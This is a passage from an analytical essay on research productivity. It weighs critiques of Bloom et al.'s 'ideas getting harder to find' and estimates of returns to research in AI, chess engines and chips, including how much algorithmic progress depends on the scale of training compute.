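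The choice of what counts as one idea can reverse the result. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculate that chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,000-fold. If each idea adds a fixed percentage instead, productivity fell 18-fold.

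In a response printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues say that ideas have no natural unit. They chose exponential growth because living standards in countries like the United States have grown exponentially for more than a century. They think the critique does not undermine their main claim that sustaining exponential growth takes ever more research.

DeLong's objection is a fair complaint about the word "harder", but it doesn't change the law of motion. A β of 0.2 already implies that each researcher's absolute contribution rises as the technology improves, while the percentage contribution falls. The two measures move in opposite directions only when β is between 0 and 1. Above 1, research productivity falls by either measure. For corn, research effort rose more than fivefold while yields grew roughly in a straight line, so each unit of research added fewer bushels and a smaller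 percentage.

It is reasonable to measure AI's algorithmic progress in percentages. If scores on a capability index rise with the logarithm of effective compute, every doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points, so a lab that wants the same capability gain every year needs the same percentage gain in efficiency every year. If AI's usefulness rises faster than such an index suggests, DeLong's objection still partly applies.

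### Problems with the case studies

Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition of an idea changes from case to case. For chips and crops, an idea is a fixed percentage improvement. For medicine, it is a fixed number of years added to life expectancy, because life expectancy has risen roughly in a straight line. If economists choose the unit so that the past output of ideas looks steady, they will find falling research productivity whenever the number of researchers goes up, whatever the pace of progress.

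The criticism is right that the medical figures shouldn't be lumped together with the rest. But productivity still isn't constant when the medical cases are switched to percentages. By the critics' own estimate, output then rose 2.2-fold while the number of researchers rose 4.2-fold, so productivity nearly halved. The critics find a rise in productivity, of about 1.2-fold, only by assuming that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, because the risk of dying climbs steeply with age. The economists reply that straight-line progress from rapidly growing research strengthens their case, since exponential progress would have taken even more research.

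The chip estimate is open to a different attack. Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could eliminate the 18-fold rise:

- Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces it to 8-fold, a figure that is already in the original paper.
- If half of the remaining research was for other uses, such as solar cells and sensors, it falls to 4-fold.
- If the best engineers left for software, and the average chip researcher now produces a quarter as many ideas, there is no rise at all.
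- If large, ageing companies take twice as many researchers to get the same idea into production, finding ideas has become twice as easy.

Only the first adjustment is based on measurements of the chip industry. The critics call the others a hypothetical exercise and think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and his co-authors ask whether anyone believes that as many equally good researchers worked on Moore's Law in 1975 as in 2005.

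However, measuring effort in wages adjusts for talent only if pay reflects it. Guzey and colleagues give the example of Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers. In 1976 he earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard, only about 22% more than the average male graduate. If exceptional people move to another industry, the one they leave can lose a much larger share of its talent than of its wage bill.

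For chips, β was small even before these adjustments. A fourfold rise in effort would imply a β of about 0.09, and no rise would imply zero. The adjustments make it less certain that chip ideas got harder to find at all, but they strengthen the conclusion that any increase in difficulty was mild.

#### New fields and the economy-wide figure

Even perfect case studies couldn't show that ideas in general are getting harder to find, because new fields keep opening up. Someone studying computing a century ago would have measured progress in mechanical gears, electromechanical relays or vacuum tubes. Research on all three could have run into diminishing returns, and nobody could have predicted the transistor from that. In an interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, Bloom himself called it "pretty obvious" that individual areas slow down, and said the question is whether enough new fields make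 up for it.

If new fields made up for the decline in old ones, research productivity for the whole economy would hold steady. Bloom and his co-authors find that it fell 41-fold.

Total factor productivity is a poor measure of innovation, though. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy at birth increased by 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. The statistic reflects recessions, management and how well an economy uses its resources, as well as technology. It also misses most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia, which can lower measured output by replacing encyclopedias that people used to buy.

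These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 41, and with it the β of 3.4, but weaker reasons to think that research productivity stayed constant. If the 1930s figures are right, constant research productivity would require actual productivity growth in the 2000s to have been about 41 times the measured rate. Most of the 41-fold fall comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, and the slowdown in measured growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

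The effort figure also has weaknesses. It includes spending on films, music and books and leaves out research abroad. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the aggregate data could be better, but they don't expect reasonable changes to reverse the result.

### Whether growth is harder to find than ideas

Another objection is that growth per unit of research has fallen, but not because ideas are harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tracked patenting by all US firms over 45 years. The average number of patents per unit of research spending rose, and patenting responded at least as strongly as before when firms increased their research. The link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its output per worker stayed fairly steady, while the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain fell.

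If patents are a good measure of ideas, research is about as productive as it was, and something else is holding growth back. An essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

But a patent can protect a breakthrough or a trivial change. Firms might be getting more patents from the same research because they divide their inventions into smaller pieces or file more readily. The steady link between patents and productivity is some evidence against this, since an increase in trivial patents should have weakened that link.

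The two sets of findings are also easier to reconcile than the title suggests. Fort and colleagues relate a firm's productivity growth to the growth of its patenting. A firm that obtained 100 patents every year would have no patent growth. To increase its patents by 5% a year, it would probably need more research each year, even if each patent took no more effort than before. Individual ideas can therefore stay equally easy to find while exponential growth takes more and more research. Bloom and his co-authors set out to measure how much research that growth takes.

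The patent evidence counts against the view that a shortage of ideas is the main cause of slow economic growth. It is less relevant to chips or crops, where the measure of progress is technical and doesn't depend on whether a firm can sell its products.

### Why difficulty rises

Measured research productivity depends on both how hard the remaining ideas are to find and how good researchers are at finding them. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that, for growth in general, ideas get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them and devote more resources to the search. In the very long run, the improved ability and added resources have generally outweighed the increased difficulty, since growth has sped up over most of history. Chip designers had far better software in 2014 than in 1971, but research productivity still fell.

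One explanation for the fall is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Romer, whose model had assumed constant research productivity, agreed with Jones in a 2018 interview that some kind of diminishing returns was needed. He described one possibility as "the fishing-out effect", in which each discovery leaves fewer to find. The early gains in AI from removing duplicated training text fit this description.

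Another explanation is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. In a 2009 study that Bloom and colleagues cite, Ben Jones (not Charles Jones) found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. If a career lasts forty years, someone who needs ten years to reach the frontier of a field has thirty left for original work. Someone who needs twenty has only twenty left, and so produces a third less even if the remaining problems are no harder. Unlike fishing-out, this burden would ease if researchers learned faster.

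Part of the measured fall may have little to do with ideas getting harder to find. Besides the ageing companies and departing talent in the chip example, Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be shifting towards "defensive" research to protect their market position. Such research raises measured effort without improving the technology much.

#### The thin tail

Ideas can also get harder to find because very good ones are rare to begin with. If each research project produces a design of random quality and researchers keep the best one so far, then the better that design is, the more projects it takes to beat it. How quickly that number rises depends on the tail of the quality distribution, meaning how fast designs become rarer as quality increases.

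Suppose first that designs of twice the quality are always eight times as rare. One design in 8 has a quality above 2, one in 64 above 4, and one in 512 above 8. Each time the record doubles, beating it takes eight times as many attempts, which is the law of motion with β = 3.

With a thin tail, good designs become rarer much faster. If each extra point of quality makes a design ten times as rare, one design in a thousand scores above 3, one in a million above 6 and one in a trillion above 12. Doubling the record from 3 to 6 then makes further improvement a thousand times as hard, and doubling it again to 12 makes it a million times harder still. So β keeps rising as the technology improves, and exponential growth soon becomes impossible at any realistic rate of testing.

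Charles Jones offers a way out of this problem in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023). New ideas are often combinations of existing ones, as recipes are combinations of ingredients, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ingredients. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand combinations, twenty allow about a million and forty allow about a trillion. In the thin-tailed example, the expected best scores from that many attempts are about 3, 6 and 12, so doubling the number of ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe. If each unit of research effort adds a fixed number of ingredients, β is 1, and exponential growth is possible again as long as research effort keeps growing.

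This only works if researchers can find the best recipes among all the new combinations. If testing can't keep up, the thin tail matters again and β starts to rise. An estimate of β from past decades would then be too low for the decades ahead.

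## How fast difficulty rises in AI research

Researchers usually estimate the **returns to research**, r = λ/β, to compare how fast ideas get harder to find in AI, the chip industry and the wider economy.

r is the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research effort yields. If a field doubles the total research it has ever done and its methods become four times as efficient, r is 2, because efficiency has doubled twice. If they become only 1.4 times as efficient, r is 0.5.

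The usual estimate follows from the law of motion. Efficiency grows at a rate of δ · R^λ · A^(−β), which stays constant only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β). This happens when λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort.

As long as growth is steady, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. That is 1.4 times as much if r is 2, twice as much if r is 1, and sixteen times as much if r is 0.25.

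Ideas get harder to find whenever β is positive, even if r is above 1. Each doubling takes more effort than the last, and a high r only means that the increase is mild. Forecasters care whether r is above 1 because progress could then speed up by itself if AI systems did all the research.

### The choice of inputs

Suppose a lab triples its algorithmic efficiency every year, which is about 1.6 doublings, while its research staff doubles. Efficiency then doubles about 1.6 times for each doubling of staff, so r is about 1.6. If we instead measure research effort by the computing power used for experiments, which quadruples (doubles twice) every year, r is about 0.8. For the same lab and the same progress, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.5 times as much effort as the last if we count staff, and about 2.4 times as much if we count computing power.

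Each calculation credits a single input with progress that needed both. Neither reveals what would happen if that input grew alone.

A better count of research effort includes both staff and computing power. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated that each year after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in the field tripled. They weighted computing power at two-thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, which gives an r of about 0.95. Counting only staff would give 1.3, and counting only computing power would give 0.85.

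### Image recognition and chess

Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes an early study of research productivity in AI, Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*. Besiroglu measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on a topic. In computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, this number rose about tenfold, but progress on the standard tests did not visibly speed up, so progress per researcher fell. Language processing showed the same pattern.

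A tenfold rise in effort with no faster progress implies that research productivity fell about tenfold. Calculating β also requires knowing how much the technology improved. If it improved a millionfold, β would be about 0.17, as low as for chips. If it only doubled, β would be about 3.3, as high as for the whole economy. Scores on tests such as MMLU can't show how much the technology improved because they stop at 100%.

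*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measured efficiency instead. Its best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each new version gains in Elo, the rating system for chess players, and a gain of about 99 points is equivalent to doubling the program's computing power. The paper measured research effort by the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out proposed changes. The data contain 255 readings of efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

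Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full law of motion to the data, they estimated r at only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Their model allowed for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions.

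Simple division can give a badly wrong estimate of r when growth isn't steady. If Stockfish's developers had run the same number of tests every year, effort would have grown by zero and the formula would have given an infinite r, even though constant effort had produced all the progress. The actual Stockfish estimate probably has a milder form of this problem, because it counts gains that a constant amount of testing would have brought anyway as the result of growth in testing.

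The chess data also support step 3 fairly directly. The estimate of β is 0.48, with a standard error of 0.07, so if the model is right, chess improvements almost certainly got harder to find.

The model fits the chess data significantly worse if it assumes that the amount of testing has no effect on progress (p = 0.004). For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.25, but the same test could not rule out that measured research had no effect (p = 0.13). US research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β.

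The chess result still doesn't prove that more testing caused faster progress. Developers may run more tests when the program seems about to improve, and the three authors could not correct for this.

### Other kinds of software

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate of efficiency, which they compared with the number of publishing authors.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r by simple division | Central estimate of r (90% range) |
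|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.5 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.7 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.2 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.5 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best way to allocate resources within fixed limits.

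The central estimates come from a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. The starting range for r was wide, from about 0.03 to 37. A single observation narrowed it a great deal in every field, but one observation can't show whether the model is right.

The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, is also one of the least secure because nobody had measured the two-year doubling time directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the two-year doubling of Moore's Law and another paper's finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

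Epoch AI's research summary, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives the chess estimate the most weight because it has the best data, but still calls it very plausible that returns in software exceed 1. The chess estimate measures input in tests, while the others measure it in people. Some of the gap between 0.8 and 1.4 could therefore come from the choice of input, as it did for the imaginary lab, rather than from chess being a harder field to improve.

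### Language models

Ho and Whitfill used the same Bayesian method on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% range of about 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two fields were 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so r could be above or below 1 in either.

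At these central values, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 to 1.8 times as much effort as the last. The chess estimate implies 2.3 times, and the figure for chips was about 1.14 times. Difficulty would then be rising faster in AI research than it did in chip research, but far more slowly than in research across the whole economy.

These estimates are weaker evidence for step 3 than they appear. The Bayesian method allows only positive values of β, so it assumes that ideas get harder to find and estimates only how quickly. Evidence that they do get harder has to come from other sources, such as the chess data and Besiroglu's finding that progress did not speed up with ten times as many researchers.

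The separate values of λ and β also look doubtful. Chan and colleagues average them across the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. This λ means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of stepping on toes. The ratio may be about right even if both values are too high, because only the ratio can be estimated from steady growth. But any use of the separate values, such as predicting how quickly progress would respond to a sudden increase in effort, relies on a λ that few economists would accept.

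### Which way the errors push

#### Ideas from other fields

The estimates don't count some of the researchers whose ideas language models use. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which researchers developed for image recognition. Leaving out such work biases r only if the omitted research grew at a different rate from the counted research.

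Suppose a field's own effort doubles in a year from 100 to 200, while useful research elsewhere rises from 300 to 360. Total effort has then grown 1.4-fold. If efficiency tripled, the true r is about 3.3, but counting only the field's own effort gives 1.6. A young field usually grows faster than its neighbours because it starts from a low base, so leaving out research elsewhere probably makes the estimate of r too low. The same applies to the OpenAI estimate if, as seems likely, academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI's.

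#### Papers and authors

Ho and Whitfill say their measure of effort counts papers, while Chan and colleagues say it counts authors. The difference may matter little for growth rates, because *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that growth in the number of authors accounts for nearly all the growth in computer science papers.

That study also found that many of the new authors publish little. Average output rose by over 40% among authors who were already publishing, but the newcomers kept the overall average almost unchanged. If people who publish little also contribute little to progress, the number of authors has grown faster than useful effort, and the estimate of r is too low.

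Two other omissions have the opposite effect. Counting authors leaves out the computing power behind each paper and the people at companies who don't publish their work. If both grew faster than the number of authors, total effort grew faster than the estimates assume, and the estimates of r are too high. This error could be large, since counting computing power alongside staff lowered r from 1.3 to 0.95 in the OpenAI figures.

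#### Average rates of progress

An error in the growth rate of efficiency produces a proportional error in r. If research effort doubles every year, a twofold yearly gain in efficiency gives an r of 1, and a 50-fold gain gives 5.6. Both gains are within the range that the Epoch AI essay on software progress gives as plausible.

Most estimates cover only pretraining, so they miss gains from later training and from better tools for using a finished model. Including those gains would raise r. But Chan and colleagues point out that training runs grew rapidly throughout the period and that some improvements help only in large runs, so r is too high as a guide to what research could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

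A single average also doesn't show whether r has changed over time. If r was 2 in the field's early years and is 0.8 today, an average of 1.4 describes neither period and would be too high as a forecast.

Efficiency also means different things in the two fields. In computer vision, it means training a model with less computing power, while in reinforcement learning, it means learning a task in fewer attempts. Neither measure covers the computing power needed to run a finished model, and reducing that is what would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether r is similar for training and running efficiency.

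#### Few data points

With only one observation per field, the estimates depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Erdil and colleagues chose theirs so that steady exponential growth would be the typical case, which is the condition that simple division requires. This helps explain why the Bayesian estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning are so close to the simple ones. If progress in those fields was less steady than assumed, the estimates could be too high, as the simple estimate for chess was.

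Money and talent also tend to flow to fields that look promising, so research effort is partly a result of progress. The three authors note that this could make the estimates too high or too low.

#### A model of slow growth

Economists developed the law of motion for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In AI, inputs have been doubling or tripling annually. The model has no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly. But some problems can't be solved until others have been, and experiments take time to run. The value of r may still be right for the past, but it is too optimistic as a guide to what would happen if research effort suddenly became a hundred times larger.

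Since these errors go in both directions and several could be large, the true r for AI could be above or below 1. An r as low as the whole economy's 0.25 looks unlikely, though, because tripling efficiency every year would then require research effort to grow about 80-fold a year.

### Crowding instead of exhaustion

Research productivity could also fall because too many people are working on the same approaches. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on ten equally promising approaches, 100 on each, and duplicate so much work that output on each approach rises only with the square root of the number of people working on it (λ = 0.5). Each group produces 10 units of progress, for a total of 100. If all 1,000 move to a single approach, they produce about 32 units. Output per researcher falls by about two-thirds, although no approach has become harder.

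In the law of motion, this is a fall in λ, not evidence of a positive β. But data on total effort and total progress don't distinguish between the two, so someone who assumes λ is constant would conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

There is some evidence that researchers are crowding into popular topics. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unequally attention was divided among all the keywords each year. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all uses. It stayed roughly flat until 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, and then rose from 0.26 to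 0.33 in eight years.

Researchers were also moving into AI from the rest of computer science. AI gained more people than it lost in every year of the study. Of about 919,000 changes of subfield, 54% ended in AI, but this is weaker evidence because AI already accounted for about half of recent papers.

Lu and colleagues tracked ideas by counting nouns in papers. They treated a noun as an established idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as inactive after three years below that level. The number of active ideas rose after each breakthrough and later fell. The fall was modest after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that began the deep-learning boom, and much steeper after the Transformer.

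They conclude that the difficulty of research depends on how researchers spread their attention, as well as on how many good ideas exist. Breakthroughs often combine neglected ideas with familiar ones, so a very successful method can make its successor harder to find by drawing researchers away from the alternatives. The harm goes beyond duplicated work, because the loss of variety could slow research for years after researchers have moved on from the popular method.

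The measurements don't establish that much, because a noun is a crude stand-in for an idea. When a field agrees on standard terms, the rarer words disappear and the common ones become more common, even if people are still trying just as many different things. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) partly checks this with a different method, comparing the wording of pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. It also finds that computer science papers became more alike, but at a nearly constant rate that slowed slightly after 2021, with no sharp break in 2017. It attributes much of the similarity between papers to their format rather than their topics.

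Lu and colleagues don't measure how much progress each unit of research effort brought, so their study can't show that crowding lowered research productivity. Concentration can also help, because people working on the same design can use one another's tools and improvements. Capabilities have improved faster since 2024, when researchers' attention was already unusually concentrated. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient. They warn mainly about the next breakthrough, and nobody can test that warning yet.

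If crowding explains part of the fall in productivity, the estimates of r are too low for a field that spreads its effort better. Funders and labs could then recover some of the lost productivity by backing neglected approaches. This would not help if the easy ideas had simply run out.

### How to measure r better

Deliberately varying the inputs would directly improve the estimates. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they innovate. This would show how much computing power contributes to progress, which can't be estimated reliably from observational data when staff and chips grow together. Varying the number of people on otherwise similar teams would help estimate λ in the same way.

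β is more difficult to test. One could give some teams the training methods of 2020 and others the methods of 2026, and compare how much work each needs to double efficiency. But anyone who knew what came after 2020 would get the old improvements almost for free. The experiment would need problems whose later solutions the participants had never seen.

Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of better data and better algorithms. Training old and new designs on both old and new data would show how much each contributes. The main obstacle is cost, because checking that an improvement still works in the largest models can require a training run at that scale.

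Labs could use their own records to study how fast difficulty rises. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems as researchers. A lab could also retrain models using its methods from every few months of its history, and measure how much computing power each method needs to reach the same performance. Combining these measurements with records of staff and experiments would give AI research something like the Stockfish data, with many readings of efficiency instead of a single average.

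Such records would still not show whether effort drives progress or follows it. Economists usually address this problem by finding an event that changed effort for reasons unrelated to progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for one in the chess data but found none. A late chip delivery to an AI lab might be such an event, but it would only help if the lab measured its efficiency often enough to see whether progress slowed.

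## Whether growth in computing power explains algorithmic progress

Because computing power keeps growing, Step 2 rules out hardware as the cause of a slowdown. But if that growth has helped algorithms improve so fast, researchers would improve them more slowly without more chips than the past record suggests.

### Hanson's puzzle

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson noted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that algorithms seemed to have improved at a similar rate to computer hardware, to within a factor of two. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, improving far faster than most other useful products. The coincidence was odd because huge companies develop hardware through closely coordinated research, while algorithms mostly come from small groups who copy one another and concentrate on their own problems.

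Much of Hanson's data came from Katja Grace, who was compiling evidence on algorithmic progress. In one case, a standard production-planning problem could be solved 43 million times faster after 15 years. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 (about 10 doublings) and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000 (about 15 doublings).

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* quotes Grace's overall conclusion that algorithmic gains in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulations were roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. She suggested treating these estimates as optimistic, partly because people notice the problems that are improving quickly. If nobody records the fields where algorithms barely improve, algorithmic and hardware gains match less closely than the estimates suggest.

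One answer to the puzzle is that progress in hardware and progress in algorithms have a common cause. Both are digital technologies, so engineers can use formal reasoning to develop them, and engineers in both fields use software tools that keep improving. Hanson doubted these explanations because many other digital technologies improve much more slowly, and because better tools get little credit in the usual accounts of the two fields.

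He preferred the explanation that better hardware drives algorithmic progress. On this view, people always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on the computers they have. Better hardware lets them try more ideas, some of which beat the best existing method.

By 2013, processors were no longer getting much faster at doing one step after another, but computers that do many steps in parallel were still improving quickly. From the hardware explanation, Hanson predicted that algorithms for parallel machines would keep improving, while progress on algorithms for step-by-step machines would slow. He also predicted that when progress in parallel hardware slows, progress on its algorithms will slow by a comparable amount.

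Neural networks run well on parallel chips and have improved very fast, which is consistent with growth in computing power driving algorithmic progress. But heavy investment in AI could also explain this pattern, since it pays for both chips and researchers.

If computing power for experiments is the only input to algorithmic research, hardware and algorithms improve at the same rate when the returns to research, r, are 1. This explains the match between the two rates only if there is some reason for r to be close to 1.

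### How more hardware could improve algorithms

Hanson's main explanation is about experiments. He later added another possible explanation to the post, which is that people already know of algorithms that would be better on large computers but have too much overhead to be worth using on small ones.

Suppose one method for solving a problem takes n² steps for n items, and another takes 1,000 × n steps. For 100 items, the first method needs 10,000 steps and the second needs 100,000. For a million items, the first needs a trillion steps and the second needs a billion. If people move from the smaller problem to the larger one over the years, the second method will go from ten times slower than the first to a thousand times faster, although nobody has improved it.

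Hardware can therefore drive algorithmic progress by letting researchers test more new ideas (the *experiment route*) and by making some existing ideas more useful (the *scale route*). The scale route works through **scale-dependent improvements**, which are algorithmic improvements whose benefit grows with the computing power used in training.

The difference matters if a lab cannot make its training runs larger but can keep increasing the number of small experiments it runs. The experiments would still lead to better algorithms, but the lab would lose any efficiency gains it used to get from larger training runs.

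### Tests on a small GPT-2

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) describes an attempt to separate improvements that depend on scale from those that don't. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago first reviewed how several families of language models had changed since about 2017. An improvement probably depended on scale if it appeared only in the largest models, and probably didn't if it appeared in models of every size.

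The team then tested some of these improvements on a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) instead of the full 1.5 billion. They measured each improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much computing power the model would need to predict text equally well without it. A gain of 2 means the improvement halves the computing power needed.

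| Improvement | Type | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention combined | independent of scale | about 3.5×, measured on the small model |
| Multi-query attention | scale-dependent | about 1× in training, so no gain |
| The Transformer design itself | scale-dependent | 10× to 50× in large models, from published work |

Josephson concludes that scale-dependent advances may account for about 99% of the total gain in efficiency to date. The small-model tests provide little support for that figure. A test at one size can't show that a gain grows with size, and the large gains in the table come from other people's work. Multi-query attention is also a weak example, because its main purpose is to save memory. Its lack of effect on a small model may mean that it needs scale, or that it doesn't make training more efficient.

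His other example is DeepSeek-V3, which Chinese developers trained under restrictions on advanced chips. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's developers therefore made up for a large hardware disadvantage with better methods. But Josephson notes that the most important of those methods work best at scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still a very large training run.

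### The Transformer's growing advantage

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of scale more directly. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. These replaced the modern components of a tiny Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, with older ones. Most of the components made little difference. The modern way of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient as the original one. Moving a normalisation step improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate improved it by less than 5%.

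Even these figures overstate the total. Multiplying the separate gains from four modern components gives a predicted combined gain of about 3.4-fold, but replacing all four with older components made the model only 1.33 times less efficient. Older components work better together than they do in a design built for newer ones. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing an improvement usually report a larger gain from it than later papers do.

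They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at a range of sizes. For each design they fitted the curve

loss − 1.9 = a · C^(−α)

where loss is the model's error in predicting text, 1.9 is the error that no model could eliminate, and C is training compute. The exponent α determines how quickly more computing power reduces the rest of the error. It was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

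Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute, C. It is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. The Transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶. Putting the older components back into the Transformer barely changed its exponent, so their effect on efficiency doesn't seem to depend on scale.

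The other scale-dependent change corrected how labs divide computing power between model size and training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper showed that labs should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The two recommendations work about equally well at 10²⁰ operations, but the older one wastes more computing power as training runs grow.

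Gundlach and colleagues extended all these results to 2 × 10²³ operations, their estimate of the frontier in 2025.

| Change since the LSTM | Gain in efficiency at the 2025 frontier | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, with Kaplan's balance of size and data | 846× | 9.7 |
| Chinchilla balance of size and data | nearly 10× | about 3.3 |
| Everything else in the calculation | about 2.5× | 1.3 |
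| Total | 21,400× | 14.4 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of the efficiency gain, measured as a share of doublings because individual gains multiply rather than add.

The same models can show fast progress or none, depending on what they are compared with. Suppose a lab trains the same modern design with more computing power each year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, so someone using that baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress even though the lab's researchers had discovered nothing. There would be no measured progress if the baseline were a slightly older Transformer that is always half as efficient.

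#### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for the frontier applies to training runs about a million times larger, where the effect of scale might be different. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which guesses at a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, calls this heroic extrapolation and warns against relying too much on one paper.

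Small errors in the exponents greatly change an estimate extrapolated this far. In a revised sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues start from a total gain of 3,360 at the 2023 frontier, about half the 6,930 in the paper's main text. If they change the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction but hold the measured performance at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Without holding that performance fixed, the total ranges from 17 to over 2 million. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured gain in every version.

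The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, a standard technique for small datasets, one LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Other untried settings might narrow the gap further or change the slope. Checking this at frontier scale would be very expensive, and developers don't want to use LSTMs.

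The experiments leave out better data and the later stages of training, which the Epoch AI essay credits with much of the recent progress. The paper does account for a large part of the 22,000-fold estimate, but this is weak evidence because that estimate may be about ten times too high.

Some of the errors could instead mean that the share of progress that depends on scale is even higher than 91%. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from mixture of experts, a design that uses only a few parts of the model for each word. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain increases with scale, though they disagree about its size. One estimates a 7-fold gain with 10²² operations, and the other a 20-fold gain with 10²⁰.

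The Transformer's measured lead grew from 6-fold to 26-fold within the range of the experiments, which is enough to show that algorithmic efficiency varies with the size of the training run. How much of the past decade's progress depended on scale is far less certain, because estimating it requires extrapolating beyond the experiments.

### Efficiency gains with training compute held fixed

Chan and colleagues pointed out that scale dependence makes estimates of r too high for predicting progress on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers usually count as algorithmic progress any growth in capability that training compute doesn't explain, so they credit research with gains that occur because larger training runs make existing algorithms more valuable.

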